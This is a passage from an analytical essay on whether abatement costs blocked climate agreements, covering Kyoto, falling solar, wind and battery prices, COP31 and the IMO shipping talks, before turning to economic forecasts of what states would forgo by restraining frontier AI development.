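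Magraw's first objection gives good reason not to base policy on the tables, but it does not refute Sunstein, whose argument is about what officials believed. Frankel's recollections partly support both Magraw and Sunstein. He found full cost-benefit analysis of little help in setting targets, yet he recalls that American negotiators accepted a deeper cut at Kyoto after judging that it would cost almost the same as the president's earlier offer. The political causes Magraw cites explain Bush's decision better than they explain the Senate's position in 1997, when Bush was not yet president and no Democrat voted against the resolution.

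*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office, accepts that national costs and benefits matter but criticises Sunstein's proposed remedy, a global trading scheme that includes developing countries. The scheme would lower the world's total cost without changing who benefits. By the estimates Sunstein uses, warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.93 per cent of its output, the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent. To persuade China to join, other countries would have to give it generous allowances and take fewer themselves. The United States would then be paying China, and the US ratio of benefits to costs would get worse.

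They also argue that the damage estimates understate the reason to act, because Nordhaus and Boyer treated a small chance of catastrophe as a modest, certain loss. A government that sees emission cuts as insurance might pay more for them. This is a stronger argument for an effective climate treaty than for Kyoto, which would have provided little insurance. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* implies that catastrophes would have to be "exceedingly likely" for Kyoto to make sense.

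### The Senate's two conditions

The Senate adopted its resolution on Kyoto by 95 votes to 0 on 25 July 1997, more than four months before the conference and before any of the studies above had appeared. Senator Chuck Hagel, one of the two main sponsors, complained in the debate that the administration had promised an economic model for more than a year and had given up on it the week before. He instead used an article citing a consultancy's forecast that output would fall by 3.3 per cent (*Congressional Record*, 1997). He also pointed out that manufacturers, farmers and the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, all opposed the treaty.

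The senators' two conditions, no serious economic harm and new commitments from developing countries, are hard to separate. *S. Res. 98* attributes the possible harm both to the size of the cuts and to "the disparity of treatment" between the two groups of countries. Hagel quoted a draft report prepared for the Department of Energy that found that restricting six industries, including steel and cement, would mainly move their output, jobs and emissions to countries without limits. This is the positional loss, p, of the two-state example. Exempting competitors raised the treaty's cost to the United States and reduced the treaty's benefit.

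Nine years earlier, the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, even though it gave developing countries a ten-year delay. That suggests senators tolerated uneven obligations when restraint was cheap. But the ozone treaty did eventually bind developing countries, and its trade restrictions discouraged companies from moving production to countries outside it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cost.

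The senators also had different motives for their unanimous vote. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem. His co-sponsor, Robert Byrd from the coal state of West Virginia, had told a Senate subcommittee the month before that a badly designed protocol could hurt American industry while failing to address "a looming threat to the global environment".

### Winners and losers at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think scholars have paid too much attention to free-riding. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they reason that if governments mainly feared free-riders, they would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty to hold others to their promises. They find that governments often act regardless of what other countries do. They argue that conflict within each country between those who gain from climate policy and those who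 lose can explain this.

American politics in the 1990s offers some support for the view that cost was the obstacle. Clinton proposed a general energy tax in his first year in office and failed to get it passed, even though no treaty or foreign free-rider was at issue. The evidence from Europe is more mixed. Barrett describes how the European Community weakened its proposed carbon tax in 1992. Taxing energy as well as carbon reduced the advantage to countries with a lot of nuclear power, which is consistent with a conflict over who pays. But the Community also exempted its main energy-using industries and made the tax conditional on similar action by other rich countries, because it feared foreign competition.

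Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that the theory of collective action does not imply that governments will match one another or do nothing alone. The models described earlier support this. In the one-off two-state game, each state makes the same choice whatever the other does, and in Barrett's ten-country case every country makes some cuts without a treaty. Evidence that governments act independently therefore cannot rule out free-riding.

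Other countries stayed in Kyoto after the United States left, but this does not settle whether cost held the protocol back, because the treaty had become cheaper for them. The American withdrawal removed a large buyer of permits, and negotiators allowed more credit for forests. Forecasts collected in *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh Versus the McKibbin-Wilcoxen Blueprint* suggested that the two changes together would lower permit prices by 14 to 85 per cent.

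### Cost, distribution or design

Total cost alone is a weak explanation for the American refusal. In a November 1997 poll that Frankel cites, 73 per cent of Americans said they would pay 5 cents more for a gallon of petrol if that would significantly reduce global warming, and the administration's analysis implied an increase of 4 to 6 cents. But many people in Washington did not believe that estimate, and Kyoto would not have reduced warming significantly.

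The treaty was a bad bargain for the United States largely because of its design. The early deadline raised the cost, while the exemption for developing countries reduced the benefit and exposed American industry to competition. Premise 3, that costly abatement blocked agreement on climate, is therefore only partly right. The United States probably would not have refused without high expected costs, since senators had accepted unequal terms when restraint was cheap. But those costs were not enough on their own to cause the refusal, because a treaty that slowed warming more and covered America's competitors could have justified a higher cost.

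Cheap clean energy would have reduced the national cost of cutting emissions and given factories less reason to move abroad, but it would not have settled the domestic conflict. While DuPont could lose its CFC business and sell the replacement, a West Virginia coal miner would lose his job however cheap the alternative to coal became, and might lose it sooner if the alternative was very cheap.

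## Whether cheaper solar, wind and batteries eased climate cooperation

Clean energy was not yet cheap when governments negotiated at Kyoto, but it is now. Between 2010 and 2025, the cost of electricity from new solar farms and the price of batteries each fell by about 90%. This makes it possible to check whether the cost of cutting emissions was what kept governments from agreeing.

Cheaper technology could lead countries to build more clean energy, emit less or cooperate more, and people often take evidence for one of these as evidence for the others. Cooperation here means accepting limits, or paying for them, because other countries do the same. A country can install solar panels and still burn as much coal as before. A country that cuts emissions purely to save money helps the climate but is not cooperating in this sense.

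### Prices since 2010

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable power, collects cost data from projects around the world. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports IRENA's latest figures, in 2025 dollars. The battery prices below come from a yearly survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, as reported by its analyst Colin McKerracher. They cover packs for all uses, from cars to power grids.

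| | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms, per megawatt-hour (MWh) | about $410 | $44 | 89 per cent |
| Onshore wind, per MWh | $114 | $33 | 71 per cent |
| Offshore wind, per MWh | about $210 | $78 | 63 per cent |
| Lithium-ion battery packs, per kilowatt-hour (kWh) | $1,474 | $108 | 93 per cent |

The decline in costs has slowed. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024. Battery packs fell from $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and then to $108. BloombergNEF expected only a small further drop in 2026, to $105, as EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports. Packs for power grids fell much faster, by 45 per cent in a year to $70, according to ESS News' *BNEF*.

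More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that started up in 2025 had a lower levelised cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. In some respects, this measure makes solar and wind look better than they are.

### What levelised cost leaves out

Levelised cost is the price at which a plant's electricity would just pay for building, financing and running it. Analysts divide lifetime costs by lifetime output, after discounting both:

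LCOE = Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Cₜ is the spending in year t, Eₜ is the electricity produced that year, and r is the return that lenders and investors require.

A solar farm at the 2025 world average costs $667 per kilowatt of capacity and runs at 16 per cent of that capacity over the year, so each kilowatt produces about 1.4 MWh annually. If the farm lasts 25 years and needs no maintenance, its electricity costs $27 per MWh when investors require a 3 per cent return and $52 when they require 10 per cent. Dardour and colleagues put the required return at around 3 per cent in the United States and Australia and above 10 per cent in the riskiest economies. Electricity from the same panels can therefore cost about twice as much in a poor country, which a world average hides. China, which has built most of the recent capacity, also lowers the average. Outside China, solar power cost an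 average of $55 per MWh in 2025 and onshore wind $51.

The usual figure leaves out the costs of storage and the wider grid. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and where there are many of them, their midday output pushes down prices, so each new one earns less. IRENA has separately estimated the cost of supplying solar power around the clock with 95 per cent reliability. At good sites it fell from above $100 per MWh in 2020 to between $54 and $82 in 2025. Supplying power this reliably takes a lot of equipment. A project at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates will use 5.2 gigawatts (GW) of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of storage to guarantee 1 GW, at about $70 per MWh.

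For comparison, new coal power in China costs $70 to $85 per MWh and new gas power costs more than $100 worldwide, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). But gas is cheap in the United States, where power from a new gas plant costs about $53, compared with $62 from the average new solar farm, even without storage. American wind power is cheaper than both, at $40. Still, the United States, which has been the hardest country to keep in climate agreements, has less to gain from switching than the world averages suggest.

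### Learning rates

Engineers often describe falling costs by a learning rate, L, the share by which cost drops each time cumulative capacity doubles. After n doublings, a technology that started at cost C₀ costs

C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ.

Dardour and colleagues estimate that each doubling of total installed capacity cuts installation costs by about 34 per cent for solar and 25 per cent for onshore wind. After three doublings, when the world has installed eight times as much as at the start, a solar plant that began at $1,000 per kilowatt would cost $287 (1,000 × 0.66³), and a wind farm that began at the same price would cost $422.

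Each doubling of solar capacity takes more equipment than the last, which is one reason costs are falling more slowly. The world had 2,392 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, after adding 511 GW that year. At that pace, the next doubling would take less than five years, but the next three together would take about 33. IRENA expects the cost of installing solar to fall from $667 per kilowatt to $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035.

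The formula describes a pattern but does not prove that production caused it. For example, the price of solar modules dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at close to cost. Regional rates are even harder to interpret. Solar's measured learning rate is 49 per cent in Europe and 22 per cent in China. European installers buy panels that became cheap as Chinese factories grew, but the formula attributes the whole saving to Europe's own, slower expansion, so the higher rate probably does not mean that European installers learn twice as fast.

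### How much early subsidies contributed

Solar power cost about $410 per MWh in 2010, too much to compete on any large grid. Nearly all the panels connected in those years were built because a government had promised to pay more than the market price for their output. Germany had offered twenty-year guarantees of such prices since 2000. Other European countries and Japan followed, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply them.

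The learning rate gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. World solar capacity was around 40 GW in 2010 and has doubled almost six times since. If installation costs fell by 34 per cent with each doubling, they should have fallen by 91 per cent in total, and they actually fell by 88 per cent. A close fit is to be expected, because IRENA estimated the rate from the same kind of data. Capacity had doubled about two and a half times by 2015, to roughly 220 GW. Those doublings depended heavily on public support, and at the same rate they would have cut costs by nearly two-thirds.

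That is probably the right order of magnitude, but the calculation cannot separate the effect of subsidised demand from those of research, cheaper silicon or Chinese industrial policy. Governments also went on supporting solar power after 2015. It seems clear that they did so through national laws, partly to build up industries and reduce fuel imports. No climate treaty required Germany to guarantee a price for solar power. This largely unilateral support was the most useful thing governments did for the climate in those years, and it benefited every country that later bought solar panels.

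### More clean energy, but not yet lower emissions

Lower prices have clearly increased construction. Countries added more than 690 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than they added in 2024. Solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made since the Paris Agreement, according to the 2026 UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Worldwide, renewables now generate more electricity than coal.

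Global emissions have not fallen as solar, wind and batteries have become cheaper. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. They would have risen without a decline in land-use emissions, which was partly due to fewer wildfires. Emissions from fossil fuels grew by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

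Growing energy demand explains much of the gap. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) calculates that clean electricity met only about 40 per cent of the growth in the world's energy use in 2025, because much of that growth was outside the power sector. So far, new solar farms have mostly added to the energy supply, replacing some coal and gas but not enough to reduce the total use of those fuels.

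Without cheaper solar, wind and batteries, emissions could be much higher. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since. IRENA estimates that renewable power avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That estimate is high because it includes dams built decades ago and assumes that countries would otherwise have met the same demand with coal and gas in their present proportions. Even half that amount would be more than can plausibly be attributed to any climate treaty.

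### What governments have pledged

Cheaper technology should allow a government to promise more under the Paris Agreement for the same money. Most governments have made pledges. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted them for the current round, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft Text* (2026), published during that month's UN climate conference.

The pledges are weak. The UN's synthesis of 154 of them found that they would reduce emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, such as those that depend on foreign aid. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that holding warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 per cent from the 2019 level. UNEP measures from 2025 instead and puts the promised cut at 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. It no longer considers it possible to avoid exceeding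 1.5°C, and says that returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century with the smallest overshoot would take a 45 per cent cut.

Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess national policies, projects in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that existing policies will lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if every government meets its 2030 and 2035 targets. The gap is this small even though the group uses its own projection wherever a target would allow more emissions than existing policies. So most near-term pledges require little that governments are not already doing, and some of what they are doing is buying the cheapest power plants. Longer-term promises, such as reaching net zero by mid-century, would lower the figure to 2.1°C or less, but they fall due long after today's leaders have left office.

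The UN's draft text was more optimistic, crediting the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, on some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C. Those projections assumed that fossil fuel use would grow much faster than it did, and cheap solar power is one reason it grew more slowly. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have worked. Nobody has reliably measured how much of the improvement came from the treaty, national policy or falling prices, and the three are hard to separate because policy helped lower prices.

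The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that this would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Congress had already cut back tax credits for wind and solar. The United States still installed 34 GW of solar capacity in 2025, more than any other country except China and India. Solar had become cheap enough to spread despite the government's opposition to the agreement, but its low price did not keep the country in.

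### Belém and Antalya

The yearly UN climate conferences, known as COPs, show the same split between building clean energy and giving up fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a plan for doing so, but the final decision did not mention fossil fuels by name. The Brazilian hosts offered to write a voluntary roadmap instead.

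COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, was the longest COP to date and ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political decision. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame Europe. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and report that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The two accounts agree that some countries refused to sign without a commitment on fossil fuels, while others refused to sign any text that included one. Years of falling prices for solar, wind and batteries had not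 resolved this disagreement.

Delegates at COP31 settled 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a 2035 target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy that people and businesses use. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, takes such initiatives as a sign that practical work is progressing faster than the negotiations, which is probably right. But the electrification target mostly commits governments to buying equipment that gets cheaper every year, while a commitment on fossil fuels would require some producers to sell less.

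### The case that cheap technology helped

An optimist could reply that formal texts are the wrong place to look. Governments used to regard cutting emissions as a sacrifice for the common good, and many now regard clean energy as a bargain. On this view, the cost of restraint in the two-state example is now low enough that a state acts whatever others do.

Fuel importers have the most obvious reason to act. Existing renewable plants saved Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines an estimated $5.7 billion on coal and gas in 2025. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026 and fuel prices jumped, the same output would have saved $6.5 billion a year. The Philippines responded by speeding up grid connections for 1,471 megawatts of renewable projects. Thailand also looked at expanding hydropower, but in the meantime it restarted coal plants, which also let it avoid buying gas from the Gulf.

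Low prices also make climate promises cheaper to keep, and governments less tempted to abandon them. Climate Action Tracker describes the past five years as a stall, in which progress in some countries cancelled out retreat in others. If solar power had still cost what it did in 2010, retreat might have far outweighed progress. This argument is plausible but can't be tested, because nobody can observe how negotiations would have gone at that price.

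### The case that it did not

In the two-state example, each state gains whenever the other holds back. But an oil exporter can lose from other countries' restraint as well as its own, because people who switch to electric cars buy less oil. Cheap substitutes make that loss more likely, and may give exporters a stronger reason to obstruct an agreement than they had when buyers could not afford to switch.

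Existing power stations are another difficulty. Levelised cost compares one new plant with another, but the owner of a working coal plant has already paid for it and will keep it open as long as it earns more than its fuel and upkeep cost. The Energy Transitions Commission, a group that promotes decarbonisation, therefore sees closing old plants, especially Asian coal stations, as the main task now. Coal still supplies nearly half of China's electricity, although China installs more solar and wind capacity than the rest of the world combined. This obstacle may shrink, because in several large economies, including China and Germany, a new wind farm with batteries already costs less than running existing coal and gas plants, according to BloombergNEF analysis cited by Dardour and colleagues.

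Low prices also led to trade disputes. China has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making solar panels, compared with about 2 per cent for the United States and 1 per cent for the European Union. Grover reports in *Stationary Storage Leads Price Drop as Li-Ion Packs Fall 8%* that battery packs cost $84 per kWh in China in 2025, and 44 per cent more in North America and 56 per cent more in Europe. Western governments worried about their own manufacturers and about depending on a rival. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3 per cent.

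These measures make the substitute more expensive for its intended users, so it does less well on the test of access. Installing a kilowatt of solar capacity costs $1,180 in the United States and $533 in China, although permits, labour and grid connections account for part of the difference. The Energy Transitions Commission argues that relying on Chinese panels is less risky than relying on imported fuel. A country that loses its oil supplier is in trouble within weeks, but solar panels it has already bought keep working for decades. This argument has not fully reassured governments or manufacturers that compete with China.

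### Whether prices and pledges move together

It is hard to measure how much more a government promises when clean energy becomes, say, 10 per cent cheaper, because causation runs both ways. Ambitious governments subsidised solar power, which lowered its price, so a correlation between low prices and strong pledges could mean that the pledges came first. A convincing study would need price changes caused by something unconnected with climate policy.

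The collapse in solar module prices after 2022 is a fairly good test of whether cheaper solar eased cooperation, since it owed a lot to overbuilding in China. It did not lead to better pledges. Climate Action Tracker's warming projection for existing policies is the same today as in 2021, and the latest round of targets left its projection for 2030 and 2035 targets unchanged at 2.6°C. This is only modest evidence against an effect, because other things changed in those years, including the government in Washington.

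Comparing countries shows no simple pattern either. Among the five big markets for which IRENA gives separate figures, Germany has the most expensive solar and onshore wind power, at $65 and $52 per MWh. It belongs to the European Union, which has promised to cut emissions by at least 66 per cent from the 1990 level by 2035. In China, solar and onshore wind power cost $36 and $27 per MWh, and the country has promised to cut emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by the same year. Differences in income and past emissions explain much of the gap between these promises, and five markets are too few to separate their effects from that of price.

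### Where clean technology is still expensive

If cheap substitutes bring cooperation, cooperation should be weakest in the industries that lack them. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so clean electricity cannot eliminate all of its emissions. Steelmakers can replace coal with hydrogen, but clean hydrogen is expensive. Aircraft and large ships need more energy for long trips than batteries can carry, and low-carbon fuels generally cost far more than the oil products they would replace. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that change has been rapid only where it already makes economic sense, and that heavy industry needs further help from carbon prices and public money.

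Yet governments came closer to a binding worldwide carbon price in shipping than they have in electricity, where the substitutes are cheapest. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework". It would have required ships to emit less per unit of energy each year. Ships that missed their targets would have paid into a fund to help developing countries clean up their own shipping.

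Countries led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked adoption of the IMO Net-Zero Framework in October 2025, after Washington threatened its supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. They tried again to weaken it in September 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In December the IMO put off a decision for the second time, even though most countries backed the core of the design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

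Delegates left London with the outline of a weaker deal. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the deal would replace the two levels of emissions target with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It would also let shipping companies invest in clean projects, and possibly profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme and that the IMO's secretary-general preferred a compromise to forcing a vote.

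Negotiators argued over the cost of the transition and whether there would be enough clean fuel, but national cost alone does not explain who supported the framework. Its supporters included China, Brazil and the small island states, which depend heavily on sea trade, as well as much of the industry that would have to pay. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said after the December meeting that companies could not commit billions of dollars to cleaner ships until they had "a single set of global rules", according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Oil producers, whose main worry is selling fuel rather than buying it, led the opposition.

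Shipowners want a common rule because the substitutes are expensive. A company that bought clean fuel alone would lose business to rivals on the same routes, but if its rivals all had to buy it too, the company could pass on the cost. Shipowners therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as the states in the two-state example. A utility that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option does not need a treaty to keep rivals from undercutting it. Shipping is a single industry and, unlike electricity, has its own international regulator, so this comparison supports only a cautious conclusion.

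In steel and cement, the nearest thing to cooperation has come through pressure. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making these goods, so that European factories do not lose out to competitors in countries with no carbon price. The Energy Transitions Commission partly credits Europe's example for the carbon prices that China and India are developing. At COP31, developing countries complained that the levy was a unilateral trade measure. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, the levy discourages industries from moving abroad, but the treaty's members agreed on those restrictions together.

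### Less need for agreement

On this evidence, cheaper solar, wind and batteries have mainly made cooperation less necessary. Many countries now build clean power for their own benefit and would continue if the UN talks stopped. This has probably achieved more than the pledges have. Cooperation is still needed on old coal plants, oil exports and heavy industry, where somebody has to take a loss or trust competitors to do the same. Governments are not clearly better at agreeing on those than they were in 2015.

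The popular explanation that high costs held back the climate talks is only partly supported. High costs were a real obstacle at Kyoto, and the large fall in costs since then brought a boom in clean energy. But the boom did not bring stronger agreements, as it should have if cost had been the only obstacle. It has instead exposed conflicts hidden by the average cost of abatement, both between sellers and buyers of fossil fuels and between China and countries that would rather make their own solar panels.

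## The economic value states would forgo by restraining frontier AI

Most of the economic value that governments would give up by restraining frontier AI does not exist yet, and forecasts of that value range from about 1 per cent of output to several times the size of the economy. A government considering emissions cuts, by contrast, can compare existing solar farms with coal plants.

Most proposals leave today's models in use, so states would forgo only the extra value of stronger ones. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Businesses could keep finding uses for weaker models for years.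 A halt would also impose switching costs, such as the lost value of data centres built for training runs that could no longer take place.

### Tools and agents in RAND's model

The most direct estimate comes from RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and businesses can create more of them by buying computing hardware. Output in Agent World is

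Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which ranges from 1 to 10. Doubling the combined workforce, H + ωN, raises output by 57 per cent if nothing else changes. In Tool World N is zero, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population, at 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year.

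Research raises A in both economies. In one, tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In the other, Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of between 1 and 20 people.

Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The results depend most on the amount of hardware needed to run an agent, which varies by a factor of 1,000, and on spending on that hardware, which varies from 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP.

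| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Median annual growth | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with Tool World | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

A minority of extreme runs pull up the last figure, an average of 3.55. Taken alone, it would mean that an economy without agents ends up less than a third as large as one with them. The better guide to a typical run is the ratio after both economies grow at their median rates for 20 years, which leaves Agent World only about 1.65 times as large (1.046²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰). If nine runs out of ten had that ratio and the tenth had a ratio of about 21, the average would be 3.55. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger, while in about 2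 per cent of them it does slightly worse than Tool World.

### What would make up for the loss

Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output until 2045. With future output discounted at 8 per cent a year, the answer is between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP. The higher figure is for a planner who is almost indifferent to risk, and the lower one is for a planner who is very averse to it and so gives less weight to the small chance of an enormous boom. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times current annual GDP. Sytsma considers the threshold to 2045 fairly low, given what a catastrophe could destroy.

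A related calculation estimates how much an economy would gain, again as a multiple of annual GDP, if agents could start to multiply one year earlier.

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8 per cent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12 per cent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Sytsma converts the median of 0.6 into a value of about 5 per cent of GDP for each month. This probably overstates the cost of a delay, because the method moves the economy's whole later path forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. It gives a value of about 0.2, a third of the median, for an economy growing at a steady 2 per cent. The monthly figure also cannot apply to long delays. A five-year delay would cost three times annual GDP at that rate, which is more than Sytsma's own estimate for going without agents until 2045.

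### Assumptions that enlarge the gap

Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that displaced workers find something else to do, and that electricity supply does not limit the number of agents. Sytsma presents these assumptions as a way to find the upper limit of the economic gain, not as predictions.

The gap also depends on how little the tools achieve in the model. They help researchers but do not directly help anyone else, so an AI system that let a lawyer review contracts twice as fast would raise output only if it led to new inventions. The number of people therefore limits growth in Tool World almost as much as it would without AI, and the tools together add only 3 per cent to output in 20 years. If tools are worth more than that, the model overstates the cost of going without agents.

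Tool World also does not match any of the main proposals. Under MIRI's draft agreement, people could keep using existing models as agents, but general-purpose models would stop improving. Tool World has no agents, and its tools keep helping research for 20 years.

### Other forecasts

Researchers at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, cover a shorter period. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy to the start of 2030. They consider only AI's effect on cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and include both automation and AI that helps workers directly. They do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

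| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI has affected | 4 per cent | 12 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Annual growth | 2.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6 per cent | +8.3 per cent | +32.4 per cent |
| Income from labour compared with no AI | +0.6 per cent | +1.4 per cent | +0.5 per cent |
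| Income from capital compared with no AI | +3.1 per cent | +18.9 per cent | +81.4 per cent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 11.9 per cent |

Even in the modest scenario, AI has half as much effect by 2030 as RAND projects for tools by 2045, which supports the suspicion that RAND undervalues tools.

Each scenario compares an economy with AI to one without it, so estimating the cost of a halt requires comparing the scenarios with one another. If a halt left the economy in the modest scenario, output in 2030 would be 6 per cent lower than in the substantial scenario and 23 per cent lower than in the extreme one. The cost could be smaller, because the scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, and adoption could continue under a halt. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, but that people used it for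 only about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. If AI's abilities stopped improving but people used it for 60 per cent of that work, as they do in the extreme scenario, it would affect 8.4 per cent of all tasks, twice the share in the modest scenario.

Most economists expect less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists put the chance of very rapid progress by 2030 at 14 per cent. In that scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. Even then, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent overall.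 That difference would make the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050. The economists were far from certain, and their 80 per cent range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent. They also answered before the AI advances made later in 2026.

Sytsma cites one of the lowest estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade, or 1 to 1.6 per cent to output by the end of it. If he is right, a halt would cost less than one year of normal growth.

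Plan A is at the opposite extreme. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the economy would roughly double every year under the plan, even while governments hold back the frontier. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In this scenario, a country that accepted the plan would grow much faster than RAND's typical agent economy, but it would give up even faster growth in exchange for a better chance of survival.

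### Why the forecasts differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about whether people remain a bottleneck. If AI did half the work of making a product instantly, but people had to do the other half at their old pace, output could at most double. Korinek and colleagues build this limit into their model by assuming that tasks complement one another, so slow tasks hold back the benefits of fast ones. RAND's Agent World has no such limit, because an agent can replace any worker. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI mostly find that it complements human labour.

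The forecasts also differ in how they treat physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, so they stop at 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, demand for construction workers and electricians raises their group's wages to a third above what they would be without AI. RAND's agents and Plan A's robots can also do physical jobs, which removes another limit on growth.

Faster research could raise annual growth, but forecasters disagree about how much. In the Anthropic Institute's model, it adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 because experiments still depend on physical tasks, though Korinek and colleagues think their method probably understates the effect. In RAND's model, the benefits come late and suddenly. Growth barely improves where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they make up more than 90 per cent, it is more than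 25 percentage points a year faster than in Tool World by 2045.

The economists in the survey put more weight on delays in adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10 per cent, because none ever has.

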